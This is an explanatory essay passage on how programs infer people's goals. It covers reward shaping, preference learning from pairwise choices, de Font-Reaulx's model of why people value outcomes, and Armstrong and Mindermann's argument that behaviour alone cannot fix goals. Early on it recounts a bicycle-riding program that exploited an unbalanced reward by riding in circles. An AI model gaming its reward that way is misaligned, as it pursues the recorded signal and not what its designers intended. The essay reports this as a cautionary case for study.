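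Rewarding a means does not always cause trouble. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to do it without changing which plans are best. In a simple version, the program adds 5 points of reward when the traveller arrives at the airport and subtracts 5 when she leaves. The two cancel out over a round trip, and she earns nothing extra by waiting there. An earlier program that learned to ride a bicycle was rewarded for moving closer to its goal but had no matching penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

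These programs misidentify someone else's ends, not their own, since their designers built them to maximise the recorded rewards. A person could make the same mistake. If a son noticed that his mother went to an airport before every holiday and concluded that she valued airports for their own sake, he would be treating her means as an end, although she had never confused the two.

### Comparing paths that end in the same place

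A program could avoid the mistake by learning both what people find rewarding and what they expect to happen next. Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated people who chose between clips of a robot moving around a grid of 25 squares. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner, but one falsely believed that it could leave through one wall and re-enter through the opposite one, so they often preferred different clips. The program still worked out the same goal from each person's choices, though it needed about 15,000 of them to be reasonably accurate.

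The system learned faster when both clips in a pair ended on the same square. The person comparing them then expects the same things to happen after either clip, so those expectations can't affect her choice. This resembles the removal test, except that we keep the consequences equal instead of removing them. For example, we could offer Alice two dinners she believes are equally good for her health and see which one she picks.

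We could also ask the saver to choose between two versions of last year. Both leave her with the same money, health and prospects, but in one her statements showed a higher balance until December. If she prefers that one, she may care about the balance itself, or she may be thinking of how much safer she would have felt. This choice may be easier to imagine than a court order that makes her money useless.

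The simulated people chose exactly as the model says people do, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work with real ones. The method also relies on people recognising what they find rewarding. It can correct for their false beliefs about what a situation leads to, but not about why they want it. A saver with a mistaken end believes that the balance is what matters, so she might well choose the year in which her statements show a higher balance, and the program would then record her mistake as one of her ends.

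### Recording why a person wants something

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx thinks that programs should also represent the *reasons* people have for valuing things. His example in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. A utility function can represent that she values being vaccinated and not having flu, but not that she values the first because of the second. A program that treated vaccination as rewarding in itself would misinterpret her choice and miss the chance to learn that she wants to avoid flu.

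He proposes to calculate the value of an outcome *o* from its worth in itself and the difference it makes to other outcomes:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Here r(o) is what the outcome is worth in itself, and x₁ to xₙ are the other outcomes it affects. The impact of *o* on an outcome *x* is the expected value of how *x* turns out if *o* happens, minus the expected value if *o* doesn't happen:

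Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x|o) + V(not x)P(not x|o)] − [V(x)P(x|not o) + V(not x)P(not x|not o)]

Suppose that having flu is worth −100 to Miriam and not having it is worth 0. She thinks she has a 5 per cent chance of catching flu if she gets the vaccination and a 20 per cent chance if she doesn't. The impact is then −5 − (−20) = 15. If the sore arm makes being vaccinated worth −2 in itself, its total value is 13. If she learned that she was already immune, the impact would fall to 0, leaving only the sore arm. (De Font-Reaulx adds that the probabilities should describe what the vaccination would *cause*. Otherwise, if frail people were more likely to get vaccinated, the vaccine could appear to give people flu.)

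If we know a person's reasons, we can predict what they would want in situations they have never faced. De Font-Reaulx has never met the French president's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom. He infers this from the cousin's likely wish to stay healthy, not from how the cousin has behaved around scorpions.

In this formula, r(balance) is above 0 if the saver's balance is an acquired end and 0 if it is a mistaken end. Persisting pursuit doesn't fit the formula, because the saver still pays in even though the balance has no value to her. A program that explained every action by the value of its outcome would wrongly assign a value to her balance.

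De Font-Reaulx ends by asking, without answering, what an AI system should do for a man who wants to smoke only because he falsely believes that it will hardly affect his health. Should it help him get what he wants, or what he would want if he knew the truth? Theories that count only informed desires imply that smoking does him no good, though not that anyone may stop him. If the system has recorded that his desire depends on a belief about health, it can at least tell him that the belief is false and check whether he still wants to smoke. It would have no reason to mention his health if it had recorded only that he likes smoking.

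### Goals and mistakes

To infer Miriam's goals from her vaccination, we have to assume that she is reasonably good at pursuing them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why this assumption matters. They treat a person's behaviour as the product of her goals and a *planner*, which turns those goals into actions and includes her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both. Even if he knew what she would do in every possible situation, he could attribute any goals to her by choosing a suitable planner.

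Some of the resulting explanations are absurd. The saver might have no goals and a planner that would produce the same behaviour whatever her goals were, which is persisting pursuit extended to her whole life. She might have the goal of doing exactly what she does at every moment, and achieve it perfectly, which would make everything she does an end in itself. Or she might want to do the opposite of what she does and be perfectly incompetent.

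We might hope to reject such explanations because they are far-fetched. Scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, but that doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce an explanation, and show that all three absurd ones are about as simple as any explanation can be. A sensible account of a person has to include many details about her biases, such as how far an irrelevant number sways what she would pay for chocolate, and why it sways her less when she buys wine. Reversing both the goals and the planner of a sensible account also gives an explanation that is nearly as simple and fits equally well. (They prove these claims for any reasonable programming language, but offer only informal arguments that sensible accounts are more complex than the absurd ones.)

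They illustrate the problem with a game of poker. A woman has a very strong hand, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let her opponent Bob beat her. But he has been betting with great confidence. She could fold, but she calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare cards. She may want his money and expect to win because her cards are strong. Or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and expect him to win because he seems confident. Her call fits both explanations. We could distinguish them if we could see how she reached her decision, though we would still have to know which of her thoughts were about the cards and which were about Bob.

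In practice we would also watch how she plays when she knows what Bob is holding. If she folds whenever she has the better hand, she probably wants him to win. But this assumes that she plays sensibly to get what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this *normative* and argue that no amount of observed behaviour can establish them. People usually agree about what others want, which suggests that they share many such assumptions.

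*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, points out that when two physical theories make exactly the same predictions, a physicist can use either. The choice between two accounts of a person's goals matters even when they predict the same behavior, because someone may act on it. The saver's son can predict next month's deposit equally well whether he believes his mother loves her balance or makes deposits out of routine, but only the first belief gives him a reason to add to the balance.

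More recent work has mostly looked for assumptions that make the problem solvable. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares methods from economics and machine learning, notes that we can always construct rewards that fit a person's choices perfectly. If Alice chooses vegetables nine times out of ten, we can set each food's reward to the logarithm of how often she picks it, and the model will predict those frequencies exactly. The paper also describes research on professional tennis that assumes servers want to win and infers what they *believe* about where to aim. It reports a 2021 proof that, when people's beliefs are known and they choose well, observing them in two sufficiently different environments determines their rewards up to a constant. This supports varying Alice's menu, but it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, whose absurd explanations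 fit a person's behaviour in every environment.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives conditions under which one method can separate reward from anticipated value. Two of these are that rewards depend only on the person's situation and that the result of each action is certain. If rewards can also depend on the person's actions, the method can no longer separate the two. For example, a traveller who felt a thrill on arriving at an airport and an equally strong pang on leaving would take the same trips as one who felt neither.

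Another response is to accept the uncertainty and work out which possibilities remain. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives the set of actions an AI system could take in a new situation, consistent with its past behaviour. The son could similarly look for a present that his mother would be glad of under every plausible explanation of her saving, perhaps lunch with him.

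Most people would start by assuming that the saver is roughly rational. This is usually fair, and it rules out the possibility that she hates money and keeps failing to get rid of it. But it also favours one of the three conditions over the others. If she keeps paying into the frozen account, she is acting sensibly only if she loves the balance for its own sake. An observer who always prefers the explanation on which people make the fewest mistakes will therefore take routine for an acquired end, most readily in people who have lost track of what they were doing.
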